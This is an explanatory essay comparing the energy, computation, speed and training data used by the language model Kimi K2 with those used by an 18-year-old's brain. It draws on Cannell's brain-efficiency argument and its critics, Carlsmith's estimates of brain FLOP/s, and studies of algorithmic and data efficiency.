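He started with reliability. If a device uses only about 0.02 eV per bit, random heat flips the bit 49 percent of the time, which makes the device useless. At 0.1 eV, the error rate falls to 1 percent. At around 1 eV, a whole GPU built from the smallest possible transistors would make only about two errors a month.

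Next he estimated the energy used by wiring, which takes up most of the volume of both brains and chips. He treated a wire as a row of tiny devices about a nanometre long, each of which uses the bit energy again to pass the bit on. Reliable signalling then takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre, which he found was close to measured values for real chips. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of wiring, or 10¹⁸ nanometres, carrying about 10 bits per second. Multiplying these gives about 1 watt.

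The third step estimates the power the synapses need. Cannell assumed that a synapse multiplies its incoming signal by a stored strength with up to eight bits of precision. Because the signal is carried by charged particles and is noisy, each multiplication at this precision requires about 100,000 particles, at roughly 0.1 eV each. The brain would need between 0.1 and 1 watt to perform 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of these operations a second.

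Finally, he compared the total for wiring and synapses, at least one or two watts, with the brain's actual consumption, which he put at 10 watts. That leaves room for improvement of about one order of magnitude.

He checked the result against GPUs, which he estimated to be one to two orders of magnitude from their practical limits. The brain achieves similar throughput with about a thirtieth of the energy, so it should be at least as close to its practical limits.

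The synapse figure depends strongly on the assumed precision. Noise grows as the square root of the number of particles, so each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many. If five bits were enough, the minimum would fall by a factor of about 64. Cannell cited measurements of about five bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. But he argued that the most precise synapses dominate the average cost, and that artificial networks need five to eight bits per parameter to learn well.

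### The objections

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by DaemonicSigil, argues that the first three steps do not describe thermodynamic limits. A reliable bit may need 1 eV to hold it in place, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and must lose only *kT* ln 2. A computer also doesn't have to multiply with noisy crowds of particles. The post puts the minimum energy for multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally below 0.32 eV, compared with the roughly 6,000 eV it attributes to Cannell's method. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

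Cannell replied that he had meant only "conventional non-exotic irreversible computers", the kind that people know how to build. He thought reversible computers, which recover the energy of their bits, might never be practical at room temperature. Another commenter objected that "near thermodynamic limits" sounds like a law of nature, when the claim depends on a bet that engineers won't make reversible computing work. Cannell agreed that he should have specified conventional computation every time.

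The narrower claim is still useful, but it is less certain than the word "thermodynamic" suggested. Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the limit. He and Cannell could both be right if they meant different limits.

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes (2023) disputed the wiring step even for conventional wires. He explained that chips waste energy by running their wires at a higher voltage than the wires need. A signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to stand out from the noise in a wire, but an ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so chip designers use 500 millivolts for both. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so a voltage about 700 times too high uses roughly half a million times the necessary energy.

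Byrnes listed several ways around the mismatch, including a tiny voltage converter at each transistor and mechanical switches that respond to much smaller voltages. Some exist as laboratory demonstrations. He considered them sound in principle but very hard to manufacture, and was not counting on them. His estimate for wires at today's voltages was also close to Cannell's supposed limit, which undermines one of Cannell's best pieces of evidence, the match between that limit and real chips. The match may only show that both calculations describe chips as people build them now. Cannell replied that evolution and engineers had reached a similar tradeoff between size and energy with very different materials. He took this as a sign of a real barrier, though he called his earlier use of the word "fundamental" regrettable.

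DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Ege Erdil each won $150 in a contest for checking Cannell's claims, and Cannell contributed part of the prize money. The organiser judged entries on whether they made new technical arguments, so the awards don't show who was right.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, discussed related questions with two physicists. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. He noted that biological systems sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert said that the brain's huge energy use suggests evolution has optimised it heavily for energy. He also reported that physicists in his field regard reversible computing as a non-starter. These views fit Cannell's narrower claim fairly well, though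 neither physicist endorsed Cannell's estimate of one order of magnitude.

### How much room hardware has above the brain

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve, roughly estimated that Landauer's limit would allow a computer to perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule without reversible computing. That is about 600,000 times his estimate for the brain, 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule.

Davidson's figure allows only about a dozen bit erasures per FLOP, which together use about 0.2 eV. Cannell's minimum for one operation at a synapse is about 10,000 eV, or 50,000 times as much. Nearly five of Davidson's six orders of magnitude therefore come from assuming hardware that uses almost no extra energy to deal with reliability, noise or wiring. The remaining one is roughly the gap that Cannell found between the brain and his practical minimum. Their disagreement is about what engineers will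 be able to build, since they agree quite closely about the brain.

Cannell doubted that anyone could gain six orders of magnitude easily. He compared that gain to the gap between the 286, a 1980s personal computer processor, and Nvidia's RTX 4090, which took a whole industry 40 years to close. He also argued that Davidson's kind of limit can't be reached without fully reversible logic, since even the smallest conventional multiplier uses far more than a tenth of an electronvolt.

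A chip that performs 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule could improve by a factor of about 75 million before reaching Davidson's limit. But if today's chips are as close to their limit as Cannell estimated chips were in 2021, they could improve by only a factor of 10 to 100. Better hardware would then soon add little to an AI system's performance per joule, and further gains in performance would have to come from software or from using more energy.

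A limit on operations per joule doesn't limit the total number of operations, though. One commenter told Cannell that the physical limit hardly mattered because AI developers could "just make more GPUs". Cannell answered that this takes time, and that in 2023 Nvidia was not yet making a million of its best GPUs a year. His answer is about how fast factories can expand, which is a separate constraint from heat.

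### The energy line for Kimi K2 and the 18-year-old

Kimi K2's pretraining took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated from its size and number of training tokens. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, this is 7.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 2.1 million chip-hours. If each chip and its share of the supporting equipment draws 1 kilowatt, the training run used about 2 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

A 20-watt brain running for 18 years, or about 158,000 hours, uses about 3 megawatt-hours (MWh). Training the model therefore took roughly 650 times as much energy as the person's brain used in that time.

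Every number in this calculation could reasonably be different. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Model's energy as a multiple of the person's |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 650 |
| Three times the computation, to allow for experiments, failed runs and later training | 2,000 |
| Chip sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1,300 |
| Chip sustains 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 440 |
| 0.7 kilowatts per chip | 460 |
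| 1.5 kilowatts per chip | 1,000 |
| Brain uses 10 watts, as Cannell assumed | 1,300 |
| Person's whole body counts, at 100 watts | 130 |

The ratio falls to about 60 if all the changes that favour the model are right, and rises to about 12,000 if all those that favour the person are right. The person uses less energy throughout this range. Counting the body makes the largest single difference, and there is a good case for counting it, because a brain can't grow up without one. But then there is also a case for counting the energy used to grow the person's food and to manufacture the chips.

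The result changes if the sheet includes only the energy used on the task. Suppose the person writes a report in an eight-hour day, Kimi K2 writes one using a million tokens, and both reach the pass mark. The person's brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours (kWh), and the model uses between 0.04 and 0.4 kWh, depending on how much of the chips' capacity it uses. The two use roughly similar amounts of energy, and a model that needed only 100,000 tokens would use less than the brain.

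The training energy also matters less when many copies of a model are in use. If copies of Kimi K2 did the work of more than about 650 18-year-olds, the model would have used less training energy per worker than they did. Spread over a billion answers, the training run adds about 2 watt-hours to each.

### Whether energy limits AI

In 2022 Cannell estimated the yearly cost of running his thousand brain-sized agents, assuming each used 1 kilowatt. Power and cooling would cost about $2,000 per agent. Renting the hardware at the lowest market prices, with power included, would cost about $5,000 per agent, and enterprise GPUs would cost at least four times as much, or around $20,000.

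Kokotajlo denied that energy was a taut constraint partly because he thought it made up less than a tenth of the cost of computation, with hardware and buildings making up most of the rest. If so, chip designers could waste energy whenever that made a chip faster or cheaper to manufacture. Cannell's figures imply a somewhat larger share, from 10 percent at the enterprise price to 40 percent at the lowest price. But even at 40 percent, doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an agent from $5,000 to $7,000, which is unlikely to affect whether anyone builds it.

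Dividing the cost of the electricity a chip uses in an hour by its hourly rent gives electricity's share of the rent at current prices. For example, a 1-kilowatt chip that rents for $2 an hour uses 10 cents' worth of electricity at 10 cents per kWh, so electricity is 5 percent of the rent. At these illustrative prices, Kimi K2's training run would have cost about $4 million in chip rent and used about $200,000 worth of electricity. A 500-token answer would use at most about 0.2 watt-hours, so the electricity for a thousand answers would cost at most about two cents. A meter at the data centre would give a better figure because it would include the electricity used by cooling and idle machines.

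However, energy can be scarce even when it is a small share of the bill. The share depends on the price of the electricity a company manages to buy, and the company may be unable to buy more near that price. For example, a data centre with a 100-megawatt grid connection can run 100,000 chips that need 1 kilowatt each. At the prices above, the electricity costs about $88 million a year and the chips earn about $1.75 billion in rent. If the grid connection is a year late, the owner loses the $1.75 billion. The owner would pay three times the normal price for power, but paying more wouldn't get a transmission line finished by next month.

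Energy is the binding constraint on this data centre even though it accounts for only 5 percent of the rent. Extra chips would sit unused for lack of power, while another megawatt would run a thousand more. A new chip with twice the operations per joule would let the site do twice as much work on the same power, which is worth far more to the owner than doing the same work and saving $44 million on electricity.

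GPUs limited AI more than electricity did in 2023, according to two participants in the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. One commenter, apparently Byrnes, wrote that an AI using a thousand times the brain's power would still cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. He added that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity to run them, and that making more chips was far harder than making enough solar cells to power them. Cannell largely agreed, calling GPU production "by far the current bottleneck", but made an exception for robots, where energy efficiency is extremely important.

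He also calculated how many AI systems the world's power production could support. He put that production at less than 5 terawatts, so even if all of it went to AI, it could run at most 250 million systems at 20 kilowatts each, or 5 billion at his other figure of 1 kilowatt each. In either case, there would be ample energy for the first human-level systems, but not for unlimited growth afterwards.

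These judgements date from 2022 and 2023, so they can't establish which input is scarce in 2026. Chiel and colleagues describe AI facilities as using vast and growing amounts of electricity, but that alone doesn't show a shortage of power, since consumption would rise just as fast if chips were the limit and there was enough power for every new one. Finished chips waiting for a grid connection would be much better evidence that energy is the limit, as would developers paying far above the usual price to get power sooner. Powered buildings waiting for chips would suggest that chips are the limit. The limit can also differ between places and change over time, and one region may have spare power but too few chips while another has chips it can't power.

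## How to measure computation and speed

We can calculate the computation used to train Kimi K2 by multiplying the model's size by the amount of text it was trained on. No similar calculation works for an 18-year-old, because neuroscientists don't agree on what counts as one operation in a brain. The computation line of the comparison sheet therefore depends on an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, and these estimates vary enormously.

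### Estimating the brain's computation

The usual method multiplies three numbers:

brain FLOP/s = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that its neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 times per second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and many older estimates used averages of 10 or even 100. Carlsmith chose a lower rate mainly because the brain's energy supply is limited. Peter Lennie had calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 signals per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings suggest higher rates, but they may detect the most active cells and miss many that rarely fire.

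These two ranges give 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. The third number, FLOP per signal, is harder to estimate. In the simplest model, a signal adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. But the real effect lasts many milliseconds as channels in the cell open and close, and one researcher allowed 40 FLOP for that alone. Ray Kurzweil allowed a thousand calculations per signal to cover interactions within a neuron's branches.

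Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible for the brain's signalling and learning together. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10 percent.

Cannell's range in *Brain Efficiency* is much narrower. He multiplied 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.5 signals a second and by one to ten operations per signal, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. He called Carlsmith's central figure reasonable but thought the report had included too many poorly informed estimates. Cannell's range is narrower mostly because he used single values for the number of synapses and the signal rate, while Carlsmith allowed a tenfold range for each. The rest of the difference arises because he assumed that a signal is worth at most ten operations, although other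 researchers have allowed far more. A year later, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell gave a wider range for the brain of 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP over 30 years, or about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ per second.

The two men used the same formula, so their agreement on roughly 10¹⁵ is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Other methods provide some check. Hans Moravec estimated that doing the retina's job takes about 10⁹ calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* derives a limit from the brain's energy use. A nerve signal travels along an insulated fibre in jumps of about a millimetre, and each jump uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so a 10-watt brain can power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. If signals travel about a millimetre per synapse, this also limits the number of signals. Converting that limit to FLOP would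 require a separate estimate of how many FLOP each signal is worth.

There is some reason to distrust all of these numbers. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

We also have to distinguish the operations a brain performs from the operations its tasks require. By the estimate used earlier, a brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations while a person multiplies two four-digit numbers, which a chip can do in one operation. Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, so a design that needed far less would not prove him wrong. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argued that much of the computation Cannell attributed to the brain might not be necessary for cognition.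 Cannell replied that this depends on what "cognition" means, and that a conventional computer doing everything the brain does could not use several orders of magnitude less energy. The sheet should count all the operations performed, useful or not, because it records the resources each learner used.

### Memory and bandwidth

A machine with plenty of FLOP/s still can't run a network well if it can't store the network or fetch the numbers fast enough. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate, so we can't use his estimates to determine which real computers could match a brain.

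The sheet should therefore list memory (in bytes) and memory bandwidth (the number of bytes the system can read per second) as well as FLOP/s. Cannell's figure of 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses at about 5 bits each comes to 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. Kimi K2's trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte at one byte each.

The difference in bandwidth is less obvious but matters more for speed. A synapse stores its strength and applies it in the same place, so the brain reads its memory about as often as it calculates. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* gives the same range, 10²³ to 10²⁵, for the brain's FLOP over 30 years and for the bytes it reads from memory. On GPUs, according to Cannell, the two numbers differ by two or three orders of magnitude. For example, a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and reads 3 × 10¹² bytes per second can do about 130 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.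 If a task needs only two operations per byte, the chip is idle more than 98 percent of the time.

Comparisons in FLOP/s alone therefore favor the chip. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes comparing communication instead. The TEPS (traversed edges per second) benchmark measures how many links a supercomputer follows each second as it searches a huge random network. A brain can't run the benchmark, but we can count the signals that cross its synapses, which AI Impacts used to estimate a rate of 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Judging by the handful of computers it compared, a machine with that score would have 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 10 to 300 times Carlsmith's central figure. This figure is higher because the brain compares better with computers when the test measures how fast they move information.

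### The computation line for Kimi K2 and the 18-year-old

Training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. To predict a token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP per parameter. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes roughly four more. GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters and trained on 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ given in *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021).

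For Kimi K2 we count only the 32 billion parameters that are active for each token:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP by the age of 18. Training Kimi K2 took about five times as much computation.

| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 18 years | Kimi K2's training as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
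| 10¹³ (Carlsmith's low end) | 6 × 10²¹ | 500 |
| 10¹⁴ (Cannell's low end) | 6 × 10²² | 50 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central figure, Cannell's high end) | 6 × 10²³ | 5 |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith's high end) | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.05 |

A factor of five is small compared with Carlsmith's range, which spans a factor of ten thousand. At the top of that range, the person has used about 20 times as much computation as the model, so we can't tell which used less. Leaving out sleep would cut the person's total by about a third, which is too little to matter much here. The 650-fold energy gap is much better established, because a brain's power use is far easier to measure than the number of operations it performs.

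Comparing the computation used for a single task gives a clearer result. In an eight-hour day of report writing, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Kimi K2 uses 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a million tokens, about 450 times fewer. Even if the brain runs at only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the model uses four to five times fewer. Most of the brain's operations that day are unrelated to the report, but the person can't switch them off.

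### Algorithmic efficiency

Kimi K2's figure describes one model from July 2025. Later developers could reach the same level of performance with less computation because they have better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures this improvement. If matching a certain test score took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP one year and 10²⁴ FLOP the next, algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate for recent models, using the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability, *C*, depends on its training computation, *F*, as follows:

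*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the amount of capability gained from extra computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Developers usually improve their methods and use more computation at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two made a model better. To separate them, Ho and colleagues measured *k* within families of models that were trained with the same methods but differ in size, and found an average of 0.168. They then calculated *b* for models at the frontier and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

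The estimate of a sixfold fall each year is uncertain. Only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. Because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent, small differences in it have large effects. LLaMA 2's *k* of 0.20 implies a fourfold fall each year, while LLaMA 3.1's *k* of 0.12 implies a twentyfold fall. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. Their central estimate also rose from six to nine when they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models.

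Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where such gains come from. They started from the estimate in a 2024 study, also led by Anson Ho, that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models with individual improvements removed and measured how much more computation each needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings, so some of their effects must overlap. Even after adding other researchers' results for improvements they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a factor of 100.

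Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Before 2017, the standard design for language models was the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The Transformer, which nearly all of today's language models use, replaced it. In these experiments, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that needed more computation. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a total gain of about 3,400 times, still well short of 22,000. The Transformer's advantage, extrapolated to larger computation budgets, and a better rule for dividing computation between parameters and data together accounted for 88 percent of that reconstructed gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

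If a new design's efficiency gain grows with scale, "progress per year" depends on which design is used as the baseline. Suppose a new design is ten times as efficient as an old one at 10²⁰ FLOP and a hundred times as efficient at 10²² FLOP. If a laboratory adopts the new design at 10²⁰ FLOP and then increases its budget to 10²² FLOP, its algorithms will appear to have improved tenfold when measured against the old design, but not at all when measured against the new one, because nobody has invented anything new.

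| Estimate | Result held fixed | Fall in computation per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | Accuracy of a 2012 image-recognition network | 1.7× |
| Ho's 2024 estimate, 2012–2023 | Performance of language models | 2.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models, 2012–2023 | Prediction error | at most 1.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, recent frontier models | Capability index | 6× (range 1 to 50) |

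The first three annual rates are averages calculated from the totals. The table's rows differ so much partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues mostly varied the design of the network, and they excluded better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens from their totals because the evidence was too uncertain. In the formula used by Ho and colleagues, *b* includes anything that raises capability without adding training computation, such as better data and some of the gain from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models. They use extra computation on each answer, which the formula leaves out, so part of the apparent saving in training is computation that has moved to answering.

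The largest models in Gundlach and colleagues' study had under 30 million parameters, about a thousandth of what Kimi K2 uses for a single token, so their account of large models relies on a long extrapolation. Still, their results are a good reason not to apply a rate measured at the frontier to a small laboratory with a fixed budget.

If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the computation needed to match Kimi K2 would fall from 3 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP in one year, slightly below the central estimate for the 18-year-old. If it improved 1.5-fold a year, closing the gap would take about four years.

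### Four meanings of speed

"Speed" can mean at least four things. The claim that computers are a million times faster than brains comes from comparing a chip's clock, which ticks about a billion times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a thousand times a second.

Clock rate is the number of basic ticks per second. Delay per step is how long the system takes to complete one useful step, such as producing a token. Output per second is the total amount the system produces each second, counting all copies working at once. Time to finish is how long someone waits for a completed task. A system can have a high output per second and still take a long time to finish each task, just as a delivery firm with a thousand vans still takes all day to get a parcel from London to Edinburgh.

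A high clock rate doesn't guarantee a short delay, because a step may take millions of clock cycles. Large language models are an extreme case because the system has to read billions of parameters from memory to produce one token, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. Cannell estimated in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that human thought runs at about 10 tokens per second, or 100 milliseconds per token. The conversion is loose because thought has no known equivalent of a token, but the estimate is roughly in line with how fast people speak, about three tokens per second, and read, which is somewhat faster.

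### A thousand copies

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell expected the thousand GPUs needed to store a brain-sized network to run a thousand copies of it at human speed, not one copy at a thousand times that speed. Together the GPUs have about a thousand times the FLOP/s that one copy needs, but the spare arithmetic can't speed up a single copy because every GPU has to read its share of the network from memory at every step. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3 × 10¹² bytes per second takes 27 milliseconds to read all its memory, which allows fewer than 40 steps a second. But the chip has time to use each parameter it reads for many copies, so the hardware that runs one copy at roughly human speed can run about a thousand at that speed. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell wrote that even a million GPUs would provide more copies rather than a faster one.

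Kimi K2 is a useful test case because it is a real network with a known size. Suppose 16 of these chips hold its 1 terabyte of parameters and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. When many copies run together, their tokens use different experts, so the chips have to read nearly all the parameters at each step. Reading them takes about 21 milliseconds, so each copy produces at most 48 tokens per second. During each read, the chips can do the arithmetic for about 2,000 copies. Together, these copies produce about 100,000 tokens per second, but each is only about five times as fast as Cannell's human.

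The operator could run a single copy instead. It would need only 32 billion parameters per token, which the chips could read in 0.7 milliseconds. The chips would also have to exchange partial results at every layer of the network. If this takes 120 exchanges of 10 microseconds each, it adds 1.2 milliseconds, and the copy produces about 500 tokens a second. More chips would shorten the reading but not the exchanges, so the copy could not exceed about 800 tokens a second with any number of chips.

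These figures are idealised and leave out other delays, such as rereading the conversation so far. Hosted models commonly produce tens to a few hundred tokens per second for each user, which is broadly in line with them. Cannell therefore overstated the limit when he said that extra GPUs can't make one copy faster. A single copy of a sparse model like Kimi K2 might think 50 times as fast as a person, if tokens are a fair measure of thought. But he was right that one copy can't think a thousand times as fast as a person on this kind of hardware, and that the efficient way to use the hardware is to run thousands of copies.

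Anyone can measure the speed of a particular service with a stopwatch. The record should list the delay before the first token separately from the rate of tokens after it, because a long prompt mostly affects the delay. It should also name the hardware and say how many copies of the model share it.

| Meaning of speed | Kimi K2 on 16 chips, 2,000 copies | 18-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | about 10⁹ per second | at most about 10³ per second |
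| Delay per token | about 21 milliseconds | about 100 milliseconds |
| Output per second | about 100,000 tokens | about 10 tokens |
| Time to write the report | about 6 hours | 8 hours |

The last row assumes that the model writes all of its million tokens one after another, which takes about six hours despite the million-fold advantage in clock rate. But if 900,000 of those tokens are documents that the model reads, the chips can process many of them at once, in as little as nine seconds of arithmetic if nobody else is using the chips. The remaining 100,000 tokens take about 35 minutes to write. Because a language model reads far faster than it writes, the time to finish a task depends heavily on how much reading and writing it involves.

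### What copies can and cannot shorten

A thousand copies can check a thousand contracts in the time one copy needs for one, but they are much less help with a long proof. Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing, describes the limit. If a fraction *p* of a job can be split among *n* workers, the time it takes is

*T* = *T*₁ × (1 − *p* + *p*/*n*)

where *T*₁ is the time one worker needs. Suppose 90 percent of an eight-hour job can be split. A thousand copies then finish in just over 48 minutes, and a million copies also need 48 minutes. Some waiting has nothing to do with thinking, either. A chemist's copies can plan a thousand experiments by lunchtime, but a reaction that takes two days still takes two days.

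Training is a good example of work that can be split among many chips. At 48 tokens a second, one copy of Kimi K2 would need about 10,000 years to process its 15.5 trillion training tokens, so developers have many chips process different pieces of text at once and combine the results into one set of parameters. Cannell applied the same idea when he suggested that someone who knew what is still unknown about the brain could train a thousand brain-sized agents on about a thousand GPUs in a month or so. Together, the agents would gather 83 years of experience. Whether that teaches as much as 83 consecutive years depends on the subject. A child has to learn to count before learning algebra, so having a thousand children each spend a week on counting would not teach any of them algebra.

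Fast clocks also allow methods that take many steps but little memory, an advantage the thousand-copies argument leaves out. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* gave the example of calculating a sine. If the answer is due within two clock ticks, the only option is to look it up in a giant table, but with 200 ticks, a program can calculate it using almost no memory. Brains may not have developed such methods because they are too slow for long sequences of steps. Cannell replied that methods with many parallel steps generally use less energy once the energy of moving data is included. But the commenter also suggested combining a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one, and language models already work somewhat like this when they write and run a program. Kimi K2 may need several seconds to write a program that sorts a million names, but the program runs at the full speed of the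 chip.

### Time horizons are not speeds

METR's time horizon measures tasks by the hours a person needs for them, not the hours the AI takes, so it is not a measure of speed. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon rises steeply with a model's score on their capability scale. By extending the trend, they projected a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of about 3 to 30 weeks. This projection is compatible with the AI taking either an afternoon or a year to do such a task. A horizon that doubles every five months also doesn't show that systems are working twice as fast. A newer system may well be slower than the one it replaces if it succeeds by thinking for longer.

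## How to count the data a learner has used

The data line of the comparison sheet records how much experience each learner uses to reach the same level of performance on the same task. We measure the other resources the same way, but experience is harder to count than joules or seconds because it has no agreed unit.

The data multiplier compares a learner with a baseline:

data multiplier = data the baseline needs ÷ data the new learner needs

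If an old speech program needs 300 hours of recordings to transcribe 90 percent of words correctly and a new one needs 100 hours, the multiplier is three.

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of measurement to test AI agents as researchers. Each agent received a small program that trains a language model and could run up to 100 experiments to improve it. One of the nine goals was to reach a prediction error below 1.05 bits per byte on unseen text with as few training tokens as possible. A token counted again each time the model reread it. The original program used 399 million tokens and the best replacement used 152 million, a multiplier of about 2.6. The true multiplier may be slightly lower, because the 399 million covers the original program's full ten-minute run, which ended with an error slightly below the target.

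Researchers also call a model more data-efficient if it does better than another model trained on the same data. This comparison doesn't measure how much more data the other model would need to perform as well.

### Learning curves that cross

In this invented example, two learners take the same test after seeing different numbers of examples.

| Examples seen | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
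|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A's score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Learner B's score | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

To score 40, learner A needs 10 examples and learner B needs 100, so A is ten times as data-efficient at that score. To score 80, A needs 100,000 examples and B needs 10,000, so B is ten times as data-efficient. They are equally data-efficient at a score of 60. A hospital with 50 scans of a rare disease should choose A, while one with a large archive of a common disease should choose B.

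Something similar may happen in real models. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small language models, four designs at two sizes each, on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions about facts, such as the capital of Uganda, and counted how often each fact had appeared in the training text. The count is approximate because it includes every sentence that names both Uganda and its capital, even if the sentence doesn't say that the city is the capital.

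The larger of the two Llama models correctly answered 32.7 percent of the questions about facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, and the smaller answered 29.1 percent. The smaller model did better on more frequent facts, with 88.7 percent against 85.4 percent. But judging from the overall scores, only about 3 percent of the questions were about these facts, so the smaller model's lead on them could be chance.

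Plain accuracy doesn't show how much exposure a model needed, so Christoph and colleagues proposed two other measures. One averages accuracy over groups of facts and gives rare facts much more weight. A group that starts at one appearance has a weight of 0.95, while one that starts at 64 has a weight of 0.04. The other fits a curve to each model's answers:

chance of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88/(1 + *x*)^*α*

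Here *x* is the number of times the fact appeared, and *α* measures how quickly the model learns from repeated appearances. A model has a 12 percent chance of correctly answering a question about a fact that never appeared, because it can guess or reason from related facts.

The best of the eight models had an *α* of 0.120 and the worst had 0.084. According to the curve, the best model correctly answers 34 percent of questions about facts that appeared 10 times. The worst needs about 30 appearances to do as well, so the multiplier is about three. After 100 appearances the best model reaches 49 percent, which would take the worst about 730, so the multiplier is more than seven. The size of the advantage can therefore depend heavily on the accuracy level chosen for the comparison, even when the curves never cross.

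### What counts as experience

The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) puts its model's training data at about 12.5 trillion tokens, and calculates that the other tokenizers it compared would have cut the same text into more than 15 trillion. Counted in tokens, Motif 3 would look at least 20 percent more data-efficient than an identical model trained on the same text with one of those tokenizers. Counting words or bytes avoids this problem.

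A learner can also gain more from one text than from another of the same length. The language model A.X K2 beat its predecessor by over 30 percentage points on some benchmarks, although it trained on fewer tokens (about 8.5 trillion, compared with about 10 trillion). The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the gain to better data processing. A multiplier calculated from these two models would combine the improvement in the data with any improvement in the learner. To measure the learner alone, an experimenter has to train the models being compared on the same text, as Christoph and colleagues did.

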